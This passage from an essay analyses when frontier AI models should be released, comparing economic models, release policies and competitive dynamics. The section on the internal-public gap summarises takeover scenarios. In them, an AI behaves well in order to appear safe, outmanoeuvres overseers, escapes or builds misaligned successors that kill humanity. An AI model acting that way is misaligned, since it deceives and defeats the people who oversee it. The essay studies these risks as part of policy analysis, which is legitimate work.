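
In the row for 5,500, releasing Heron to everyone has an expected value of 100 − 110 = −10 in the first period, so the planner wouldn't do it without learning. But there is a 98% chance that no fault appears, and the planner can then collect 100 in the second period without worry. If the planner can withdraw a faulty Heron, the expected total is −10 + 98 = 88, so the release is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period.

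If nobody can withdraw Heron, releasing it to everyone loses 20 over the two periods. Releasing it to 45% of the public gains about 12, because this limits the damage if something goes wrong and lets the planner expand the release if nothing does. If the harm exceeds roughly 6,000, even this partial release isn't worthwhile.

Gans's general results follow the same pattern. Learning through use is a reason to adopt faster when people can reverse the decision. When they can't, it makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can lead a mildly pessimistic one to release a little. Learning in the lab is never a reason to release earlier, and it is a reason for an optimistic planner to wait if the release is irreversible.

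The entries for 5,500 and 8,000 in the middle column hold only if releasing Heron is the only way to find the fault. If the developer could pay 5 for tests that catch half of all faults, those tests would remove 55 of the expected harm of 110, so testing first would be better than releasing Heron untested. Gans's argument is strongest for harms that no laboratory can reproduce. One of his examples is a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial but changes people's behaviour once it is widely used. Another is generative AI in schools, which may demotivate students by making assessment harder but may also give them personal tuition. He accepts that screening before sale works in fields such as medicines and building codes, where trial results carry over to real use.

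His model also assumes, optimistically, that a release to everyone always reveals whether the technology is harmful by the end of the first period. If a harm takes ten years to appear, and by then schools and employers can't easily manage without the technology, the planner learns of it too late and can't reverse the decision either. Gans does consider irreversible adoption, but not harm that stays hidden however many people use the technology.

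These points do little to justify releasing a dangerous model to everyone to see what happens. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* opposes pausing AI development but, because new technologies are hard to reverse, calls for more small-scale experiments that identify harms while people can still limit the damage.

### When the harm is extinction

In the models by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans, society survives the damage AI causes. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should run an AI that makes them much richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year it runs.

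Jones compares the extra growth with the value people place on staying alive. In the United States, a year of life is worth around $250,000 by the usual estimates, about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. People should keep the AI running as long as this ratio is lower than the growth rate divided by the extinction risk, which here is 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. So they should eventually stop, and how soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

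With logarithmic utility, a common assumption under which each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, extra money loses its value slowly as people get richer. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries about a one-in-three chance of human extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

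If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so people should not run the AI at all. Doubling the risk, which nobody can measure, changes the answer from 40 years of running the AI to none. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the results are useful mainly for showing what the answer depends on. But he also finds that if AI lengthens lives, people may reasonably accept much larger risks, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income.

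Jones's model can't show whether a pause would help, because its yearly risk never changes and nobody in it learns anything. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a post that extends Jones's work, allows for pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported a coding error in his results on pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Bostrom bases his argument on the exception that Jones found. He compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase people's life expectancy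 unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

That choice leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Bostrom adds this option and weighs it against the deaths that occur during the wait. He puts the annual death rate at 2.5%, so about 0.6% of the people who might have benefited would die during a three-month delay. When the danger is small to begin with, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.6 percentage points. This is the rule from the Heron example, with deaths during the wait in place of *c*.

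The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for a range of assumptions. If the initial risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If research removes half each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If research makes no progress, launching immediately is best, since waiting would achieve nothing. At an initial risk of 1%, launching immediately is best in nearly every case.

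Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and pausing before wide deployment. In one version of his model, researchers reduce the risk by 70% a year for the first few months and more slowly afterwards. The best pause is then about three and a half months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20%.

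Bostrom also adds safety tests. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so the tests can identify terrible systems but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. With tests, the planner decides when to launch as results come in, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, this lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results let the planner launch early, and the average risk rises slightly. The gains never exceed 4% of total value, partly, Bostrom says, because the tests are weak and infrequent. He also says tests are only valuable if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

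The most controversial part of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is its person-affecting assumption that only the interests of people alive now count. In comments on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that this practically guarantees the conclusion. Others pointed out that living people care whether humanity has a future, and that bad outcomes could include permanent servitude as well as death. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the assumption all things considered, but thinks its implications are worth working out. Much depends on the assumption, since by his account he argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Haggstrom, in a critical reply called *Full speed ahead*, treats the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

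Even someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions can't apply his figures directly to an ordinary frontier model. Delaying Heron's general release by three months delays the end of ageing by three months only if that release is a necessary step toward it. Researchers inside the company, or at vetted hospitals, could keep using Heron during the tests.

### How much a small release can teach

These models disagree partly about values, such as whether future people count. Whether they favor waiting for information depends on where they assume the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land, and call this independent learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the same about AI. Bostrom's pause relies on researchers learning from a finished system before most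 people can use it. Gans gets the opposite result for reversible technologies by assuming that only use reveals the harm.

Frontier models pose both kinds of harm. Before release, testers can check whether a model gives useful instructions for making a virus, although they may miss something, but they can't check how it will affect the labour market. A developer that delays Heron to study unemployment incurs *c* for a test with *d* close to zero, but a delay to test for virus instructions may be worthwhile.

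Many other harms lie between these, and for them a limited release can work better than Gans's model suggests. He assumes that a release to 0.1% of the public has a 0.1% chance of revealing a harm. Suppose Heron has a fault that affects one user in 1,000 each month. A trial with 1,000 users has a 63% chance of revealing it within a month, and a trial with 5,000 has a 99% chance. If the public consists of a million users, the larger trial exposes only 0.5% of them. For a fault that affects one user in a million each month, a trial with 1,000 users has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, so Gans's assumption is about right.

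Staged release can reveal common faults but often misses rare ones. If a rare fault does little damage each time, the developer can release an online service and repair the fault when it appears. If a single occurrence could be catastrophic, discovering the fault through use is unacceptable, so the value of waiting depends entirely on how well the tests before release work. The same is true of deliberate misuse, since the vetted users in a staged release are unlikely to attempt it.

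## The case for quick release

One argument for quick release is that trials with chosen users tend to miss faults that appear once in a million uses, so a developer may be able to find them only through a wide release. Supporters also argue that delay keeps benefits from people who need them, leaves defenders worse equipped against attackers, concentrates power in AI companies, and shields those companies from rivals who would give their models away.

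### Who has to prove what

Many of these arguments draw on a general view of new technology that reverses the Wingspread Statement's burden of proof. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, called this view permissionless innovation in a 2014 book of that name. He argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. He also argued that society can deal with most problems as they appear. The philosopher Max More had offered the proactionary principle in 2004 as an answer to the precautionary principle. More wanted anyone who proposes a restriction to justify it, to count the benefits it would prevent as well as the harm, and to keep it in proportion to the risk.

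Both rules allow some limits on developers. Thierer's rule, for example, would let a regulator hold back the hypothetical model Heron if there were a compelling case that it would help someone make a dangerous virus. The rules differ from precaution mainly when the evidence is thin. If it were uncertain how much Heron would help with a virus, a follower of the Rio Declaration would still want it tested, but a follower of Thierer would say the uncertainty didn't justify requiring tests.

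Thierer's view relies on people being able to fix problems later. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why they often can't. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Both sides cite this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in support of their position. People who favour quick release argue that developers should release models and watch what happens because nobody can foresee the harms, while people who favour staging argue that early releases should be small because late correction is hard.

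Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to reverse. Releasing a model as an online service is easier to reverse than publishing its weights, although even a service becomes hard to shut down once hospitals rely on it.

### Learning from use

OpenAI has made the best-known case for early release. Its policy, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release successive models early so that developers and society can learn from their use. The argument assumes that use reveals things that tests don't, that models improve in steps small enough for lessons from one to apply to the next, and that mistakes can be repaired.

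OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is an early statement of the case for release. The company wrote that releasing models had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that people often misused the models in ways other than those it had feared most. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* then argued for small steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. By releasing weaker systems first, the company hoped to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It also argued that a gradual transition would let people and governments try the systems, adapt the economy and introduce regulation "while the stakes are relatively low".

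In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained why small steps mattered so much to it. The company used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, so it treated weak systems with great caution as practice for that moment. It said this was why it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. It now expected steady progress, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

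Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked on the GPT-2 release, rejected that history. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his argument that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden AGI. He worried that the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If Brundage is right about GPT-2, learning from use is compatible with staged release, and the disagreement is about how long to wait between steps and what evidence should stop the next one.

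Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often with minor changes. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would always be so similar to their predecessors. OpenAI accepted that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

The argument about small steps is also a stronger objection to long or irregular delays than to a fixed period of testing. Suppose a company finishes a slightly better model every three months and releases each one immediately. If it starts testing each model for three months first, the public waits longer once, then still gets a slightly better model every three months, but always one model behind. The steps grow only if the company skips models, or holds several back and then releases the latest.

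Internal testers can't reproduce every situation in which people will use an AI system. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations doing real tasks. A developer's engineers won't behave much like nurses on a busy ward. But a limited release to one hospital would let the developer learn something about how the system works there without giving everyone access.

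Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". People in a drug trial have agreed to take part and know that the drug is experimental, whereas most people who open a chatbot just want an answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that the doctrine suits OpenAI's commercial strategy, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but doesn't show that it is wrong.

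OpenAI's current wording is much more cautious. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers should combine tests with limited, monitored use and be able to pause or roll back a model. Its example is a model built to work alone for long periods, which did things that existing tests hadn't covered during limited use inside the company. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the safeguards and then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence that use reveals what tests miss, but it isn't evidence for general release, since OpenAI learned all this before the public had the model.

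### People who need the model now

Delaying a new model's release to test it also keeps it from patients, scientists and businesses. This is a strong reason to release quickly only if the model would do substantial good that people couldn't fully recover later, and if much of that good requires general release.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues for faster AI mainly because of what it would do for billions of people alive today, through quicker medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. People often ask why the author doesn't focus on the next few billion years instead. The author replies that people almost never ask this outside debates about AI, and that in other decisions they accept that consequences so far ahead are extremely hard to predict.

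Even if all of that is true, delaying a new model deprives people only of its improvements over the best one already available. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today. She adds that people have barely begun to use what these models can do.

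That can greatly reduce the harm needed to justify testing. In the earlier example, delaying Heron for tests lost 5 of its 100 units of benefit, and the delay was worthwhile if a fault would cause more than 500 units of harm. If an older model already provides 80 of the 100 units, the delay loses only 1, and tests are worthwhile once the harm exceeds 100. The argument from lost benefits is strongest for tasks that older models can't do at all, which are often the reason people want the new one.

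### Attackers and defenders

Attackers and defenders often want the same ability. A model that finds flaws in software can help a thief break in or help the software's maker fix them first. If there are many more defenders than attackers, giving everyone the model might make the world safer. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post from AI Futures Notes, lists this as one benefit of public release, because more people can then guard against misuse.

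An attacker can use a flaw the same day the model finds it, but a defender has to write a repair, send it out and get customers to install it. Suppose that takes 30 days. If everyone gets Heron on 1 March, attackers have a month to exploit unrepaired flaws. If software makers get it on 1 March and the public gets it on 1 April instead, defenders can finish the repairs before attackers have access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives chosen partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, follows this approach.

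The defenders' argument is therefore a good reason to give defenders a model early, but not to give it to everyone on the same day. It still lends some support to general release, because early access would miss defenders whom nobody thinks to include. A list of partners is unlikely to include the only technician at a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains a program that thousands of companies use.

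AI Futures Notes also considers always giving the public a weaker model than defenders have. Its author thinks this could be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse for some years, but it would be costly and require discipline. If the public then suddenly got a much stronger model, society might be less prepared than if it had seen each improvement.

The post's author suspects that attackers have a bigger advantage in biology than in hacking, and a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software patch. But a developer can train a model to refuse requests about dangerous pathogens without hindering many defenders. This is harder in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a security engineer may ask the same question.

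### The internal-public gap

AI Futures Notes comes from people who fear AI more than most. They belong to the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control and eventually kills everyone. But the post tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow AI development and internal deployment. Otherwise, the delay widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the models a company uses itself and those the public can use.

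The post describes an AI takeover as a loop. A company uses an AI internally to do AI research, and that AI helps build a stronger one. The company then releases the stronger AI to the public. If that AI has the desire and the ability to take over, it does. If not, the company uses it to help build its successor, and the loop repeats. The same could happen with an AI that serves one person or a small group rather than its own goal.

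Although the disaster in this story follows public release, the post's author thinks testing just before release is too late, because the AI that did the research has already determined the goals of the AI that the company is about to release. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, whose goals are not the ones people wanted. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after a release test could have prevented it.

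Could the company simply refuse to release such a system? AI Futures Notes gives four reasons for doubt:

- The system might behave well in order to appear safe.
- It might outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back.
- It would be so useful that competition would push companies or governments to release it.
- It might escape, or thieves might steal its weights and run it themselves.

While release is delayed, society loses time to learn what AI can do, power concentrates among the few people with access, and outsiders can't use the best models for safety research or to help people reason and coordinate. A limited release provides some of the benefits of a quick release, but the author estimates that it misses most of them.

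The condition about slowing development is essential. Suppose a company's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, and the company delays its next release by three months. The gap grows to six months if research continues, but stays at three if research stops during the delay. So the argument is not an objection to slowing AI as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

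*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the same group, shows how a company could slow research without restricting its customers. Larsen and Dean propose that companies move computing power from developing new capabilities to serving users and to safety research. In their illustration, the share used to develop new capabilities falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The public could then use existing models more, while stronger ones would arrive more slowly.

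AI Futures Notes concedes that delaying release is probably good for preventing misuse in the near term. The author finds the effect unclear over roughly one to five years and thinks delay is likely to be harmful beyond that. The author also concedes that rival companies can use a public model to speed up their own research or train their models on its answers, which shortens the time before dangerous AI exists. The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it.

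The strength of this argument depends on whether internal models are speeding up AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the dispute. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, guesses that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. That guess relies partly on private data from Anthropic, so outsiders can't easily check it. The writer Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's data show that AI can still automate only short pieces of research.

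There are also ways to keep the public informed without releasing the model. METR learned about Anthropic's progress by examining the company's data. Regular reports of this kind could warn governments about what companies have built without giving criminals access to it. They would do much less to limit the concentration of power, since reading about a model doesn't let anyone use it.

### Open weights and the large companies

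The argument about concentrated power also applies to open weights. Rules that require developers to control how people use a model are easier to follow for a company that runs its model as a service than for one that publishes the weights. If governments apply such rules to the most capable models, developers may publish only weaker ones, and everyone who wants the best AI will have to rent it from a few large companies.

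*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, calls the result of holding open models back "digital feudalism". It points out that companies were already moving toward keeping their strongest models closed. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-OSS in August 2025, two days before it released the stronger GPT-5 with closed weights. Meta, long a supporter of open weights, delayed its largest open model and cited safety concerns as a reason to keep its most capable future models closed.

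Open weights have benefits that a service can't fully match. Outsiders can inspect the model for hidden faults, adapt it to local needs, and use it without sending private data to the developer. By the article's count, developers had shared over 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. The article argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. This is close to Thierer's rule, but the article leaves room for requiring outside evaluation before release and a written explanation of the decision to release.

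The objection to restricting open weights was stronger when the article appeared. At that time, according to the article, even the best models gave criminals "only negligible advantages". A year later, as Rodriguez recounts, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking. AI Frontiers also concedes that developers may be unable to withdraw open models, so Henry's argument for delaying irreversible steps applies to open release more than to anything else in AI.

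A developer could run a model as a service for six months to find faults before publishing its weights. Users of open models would then always be about six months behind, which is the kind of gap the article opposes. The delay may hardly matter to a small company translating documents, but it could be a serious loss for a firm defending itself against attackers who have the newest model.

Suspicion of large companies also draws on an older argument by the economist George Stigler, who said that industries usually capture the rules meant to control them (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). Critics of Amodei's proposals suspect something similar when a leading AI company asks for regulation. Others fear that governments could use their power over releases to shape what models tell people (*Are frontier models really too dangerous?*). These are reasons to be careful about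 who writes and enforces the rules, but they don't make a dangerous model safer to release.

### A rare fault and a dangerous ability

The strength of each of the five arguments depends heavily on what is wrong with the model. Suppose that each month Heron gives one user in a million advice that puts them in hospital. A trial of practical size is unlikely to reveal the fault. With ten million users there would be about ten cases a month, which the developer might notice if it investigated complaints.

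The argument for learning from use is strongest here, as Gans's model suggested, provided that Heron is an online service the developer can repair. The argument about lost benefits also holds, because months of testing would have kept Heron from everyone without protecting the ten people who were injured. Chaudhry's complaint has some force, since those people never agreed to be test subjects. Concern about the internal-public gap adds a little support, because the fault would probably never appear in a model that only employees use. The defenders' argument is irrelevant because there is no attacker.

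The case for open weights is weaker. Researchers can study an open model closely, but nobody can see what it does on millions of private computers, and the developer can't replace faulty copies.

Even this case doesn't justify giving everyone access on the first day, because the developer doesn't know in advance how rare the fault is. If it affects one user in 1,000, a release to ten million people injures about 10,000 in the first month, while a release to 10,000 people injures about ten. The developer could start with the smaller group and expand tenfold whenever a month passes without serious trouble. Someone who accepts the argument from use should want short stages, but needn't want to skip them.

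Now suppose that Heron has no such fault but can guide one determined person through making a dangerous virus. Learning from use fails here, because the first sign of the danger might be an epidemic. OpenAI recognises this in its *Preparedness Framework*, under which it won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for severe harm until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For models whose risks become unacceptable, OpenAI suggests giving access only to trusted users, or releasing tools that the model has developed instead of the model itself.

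Delay would still deprive patients of real benefits, but a limited release to vetted hospitals and drug companies would preserve many of them. That release could also include people working on vaccines, which would greatly weaken the defenders' argument for general release. The argument about the internal-public gap mainly supports slowing the company's internal work while it holds Heron back. Someone who thinks AI takeover is a much greater danger than a virus might still want Heron released, but would have to accept a serious risk now for an uncertain gain later. If the weights were open, the risk of a virus that could kill millions would presumably be unacceptable under the rule in AI Frontiers, and refusals, though less burdensome, wouldn't be adequate because users could remove them.

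The case for quick release is somewhat stronger if the dangerous ability is hacking. Companies can often recover from a break-in, and the same model can help them prevent the next one. The defenders' argument then supports giving defenders a short head start before wider release. But if an attack could shut down a country's hospitals or electricity, the developer faces much the same problem as with the virus.

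### Pacing for people who want speed

People who want AI to advance quickly usually resist proposals to pace it. Some call themselves accelerationists, after an online movement that *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, welcomed as an "overdue corrective" to gloom in Silicon Valley. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, speeding up when society can cope and slowing down when it can't. A pause, by contrast, stops development altogether. Leicht adds that nobody has yet worked out how pacing would work in practice.

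Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues that people who want fast progress should want pacing too: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." Leicht makes a similar political argument in *Failing the Future*. He thinks politics will stop AI progress unless someone acknowledges and manages the risks. A single disaster could delay progress far longer than a few months of tests would.

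Among the arguments against slowing down, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the nearly opposite claim that faster work on AI makes progress smoother and therefore safer. Both claims could be true, because working quickly might prevent a sudden jump in what AI can do, and releasing carefully might prevent a disaster that turns the public against it.

Suppose that releasing Heron without tests brings its benefits three months sooner but makes a disaster more likely, and that governments would respond to a disaster by freezing all new releases for two years. An accelerationist who cared only about speed should prefer testing if it lowers the chance of a freeze by more than 12.5 percentage points, because a 12.5-point reduction avoids three months of delay on average. If testing lowers the chance by only five points, quick release is still faster on average.

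## Fear of missing out and how it moves a release date

Even where a few months of tests would be worthwhile, a developer may skip them because its managers are afraid that a rival will release first. Critics often attribute this to fear of missing out. Premise 4 of the argument from precaution is that such a fear is no evidence that a model is safe. It is hard to tell whether the fear explains early releases, because managers who don't feel it can still have commercial reasons to hurry.

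### What the phrase means

The idea of a fear of missing out comes from research on social media. In *Motivational, emotional, and behavioral correlates of fear of missing out*, Przybylski, Murayama and colleagues (2013) defined it as a "pervasive apprehension" that other people may be enjoying something rewarding without you. They asked 1,013 people to rate how well 32 statements about such worries described them, then used the answers to choose ten that together could distinguish people with low, medium and high levels of the fear. When 2,079 British adults rated these ten statements, the average score was 1.89 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means "slightly true of me". Younger people tended to score higher.

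The scale measures individuals, so it could be given to the people who set a company's release dates but not to the company itself. The definition doesn't fit companies well either, since a company that comes second loses customers rather than a pleasant experience. Przybylski and colleagues also quote an earlier definition by JWT, an advertising agency, that comes closer to business. It includes the feeling that your peers are "in possession of more or something better than you".

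A developer acts out of fear of missing out when it sets a release date to avoid the loss or regret of being left behind, and gives little weight to whether that date is good in itself. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, plans to release it on 1 September after six months of tests. The developer then hears that a rival will launch on 1 June, and moves Heron's release to 30 May. If its managers never asked how many customers they would lose by waiting, or what the cancelled tests might have found, they were probably acting out of fear of missing out.

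### Other reasons for the same decision

Outsiders can see that the release date has moved, but not why. The managers may have calmly worked out that releasing first would be more profitable. If customers seldom switch companies once they sign up, Heron's developer could lose a large part of its market for years by waiting three months. The decision might still be bad for society, because the company wouldn't bear all the harm from a faulty model, but the managers would have weighed what they stood to gain and lose.

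Managers who copy their rivals may be protecting their own reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can benefit from copying other managers and ignoring their own information, even though this is wasteful for society. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the advantage as "share the blame". In this theory, competent managers tend to notice the same facts, while poor ones make unrelated mistakes. A manager who fails with everyone else therefore looks more competent than one who fails alone.

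In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on that theory, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) found that managers may copy each other even if able people don't make the same mistakes. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that releasing early pays, and that each company's market research is right 70% of the time. The rival launches because its research is favourable, but the research at Heron's developer is unfavourable. The two findings cancel out, which leaves the chance at 60%. If an early release earns 1 when it pays and loses 2 when it doesn't, it loses 0.2 on average. A manager who cared about profit would therefore wait, but one who cared only about being proved right would release, because the release is still more likely to pay than not.

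Copying can also be sensible. Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish copying for the sake of reputation from what they call statistical herding, in which people copy others because earlier decisions contain real information. A rival's launch contains such information if it came after careful tests.

Regret is another possible motive. In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed that people judge an outcome partly by comparing it with what they would have got from a different choice. David Bell made a similar proposal that year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, which considered people who give up money to avoid regret. Suppose releasing Heron now would earn 100 for certain. Waiting would earn 120 if the rival stays away, which has an 80% chance, and 30 if it doesn't. Waiting would therefore earn 102 on average, slightly more than releasing now. But a manager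 who waits and loses the race ends up 70 worse off than if Heron had been released at once, while one who releases when the rival would have stayed away gives up only 20. If regret grows with the square of the shortfall, waiting causes about three times as much regret on average, and the manager may well prefer to release.

A manager who waits is certain to hear about the rival's launch, but one who releases quickly may never find out whether the hurry was necessary, and so may never regret it.

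The wish to avoid regret can also delay a release. A manager with that wish will imagine both a rival's successful launch and an epidemic that someone started with Heron's help, while one who fears missing out thinks mostly about the rival's launch.

### What a company's records could show

The best evidence would be documents that company insiders wrote before they knew the outcome. If the managers based the release date on a calculation, the documents should include an estimate of how many customers they would lose by releasing second, and the date should change when the estimate does. Suppose analysts report on 10 May that hardly any customers would leave. Managers who were calculating would go back to 1 September, while managers driven by fear of missing out would probably keep to 30 May. News that the rival has postponed its launch would provide a similar test.

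Managers who are protecting their reputations would be less likely to copy the rival if investors couldn't compare the two decisions, or if the managers' pay depended on Heron's profits over several years. They also have little reason to launch first, since launching just after the rival gives them the same protection. An investigator could look for regret by checking whether the managers discussed being blamed for harm as seriously as they discussed being beaten.

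A launch that goes ahead after a bad test result doesn't by itself show that fear of missing out drove the decision, because a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm might calmly make the same choice. Memos can also mislead, because people sometimes write the calculation after making up their minds. Stronger evidence would be that managers overestimated how much they would lose by coming second, launch after launch, and nobody corrected them.

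### How two calm companies end up rushing

Preemption means releasing earlier than one would otherwise choose in order to get in before a rival. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption between two firms leaves both with the same profit. If going first were worth more than going second, the second firm would move a little earlier to take the lead. The firms keep undercutting each other until the cost of being early cancels the advantage of being first. But they also found that if that advantage is small enough, both firms can wait for a later date that suits them better, and neither gains by moving sooner.

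Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this reasoning to AI. Two companies start work on a model at the same time, and each chooses when to release. A model gets better the longer a company works on it, but the improvement slows down. In Qi's example its quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*). Qi doesn't give a unit of time, but if *t* is in years, quality is 0.63 after one year and 0.86 after two, and it never quite reaches 1. A company that releases at *t* and gets a share *s* of the market earns

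e^(−0.1*t*) × (1 − e^(−*t*)) × *s*

The first factor is a discount rate of 0.1, which makes money worth about a tenth less for each year it takes to arrive.

A company with no rival would release after 2.40 years, when another week of improvement is worth no more than getting paid a week sooner. The table shows what happens when there are two companies and the first to release takes more than half the market. The figures follow from Qi's equations.

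| First company's share of the market | When it releases (years) | Quality of its model | What each company earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no advantage) | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

In the last row, each company would earn 0.36 if both waited 2.40 years and split the market. But one of them could take 70% of the market and earn 0.50 by releasing a day earlier. The other can work this out too, so it plans to release a day before that, and so on. The undercutting stops at 0.38 years, or about four and a half months, when going first earns 0.21, the same as letting the other company go first and releasing a much better model at 2.40 years.

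In this example, each company makes its best choice given what the other will do, without fear or error, yet both earn 40% less than if they had waited. So an early release doesn't show that a company's managers feared missing out, even if the company ends up worse off than if both had waited.

Even a 55% share for the company that releases first more than halves the wait, partly because Qi assumes that a company that is first by a single moment gets the whole extra share. Each company therefore always has a reason to release before its rivals, however small the advantage. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, by contrast, companies can keep waiting together when the gain from going first is small.

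Qi also accounts for harm to the public, which falls as quality rises. In the example, the harm from each release is (1 − quality)², and the best time to release for society is at 2.64 years. A sole developer that ignored the harm would release only three months too early, while competition for 70% of the market makes the first release more than two years too early. If the harm counted ten times as much, the best time would be at about 3.3 years, and a sole developer that ignored the harm would release nearly 11 months too early.

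### Standards and waiting periods

A minimum standard of quality does best in Qi's comparison of policies. In the example, a regulator would forbid release until quality reached 0.93, which takes 2.64 years. Neither company could then gain by hurrying. A tax equal to the harm would help less, delaying the first release from 0.38 to 0.78 years, because each company would still want to beat the other. Promises to wait could delay both companies' releases to 2.40 years if somebody could enforce them, but otherwise the companies would ignore them.

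Qi argues that compulsory waiting periods backfire. Suppose a company has to announce that its model is finished, then wait before releasing it, and can't change the model in the meantime. According to Qi, companies would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait. The public would get the model on the same date as without the rule, but the model would be worse because work on it would have stopped sooner.

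The algebra in Qi's own appendix doesn't support this. The wait reduces the first company's earnings and the second's by the same proportion, so it cancels out when a company compares the two. Both would announce at 0.38 years, when they would otherwise have released, and the public would get the same model later. Like any delay without tests, the wait has no benefit, but it doesn't make the model worse.

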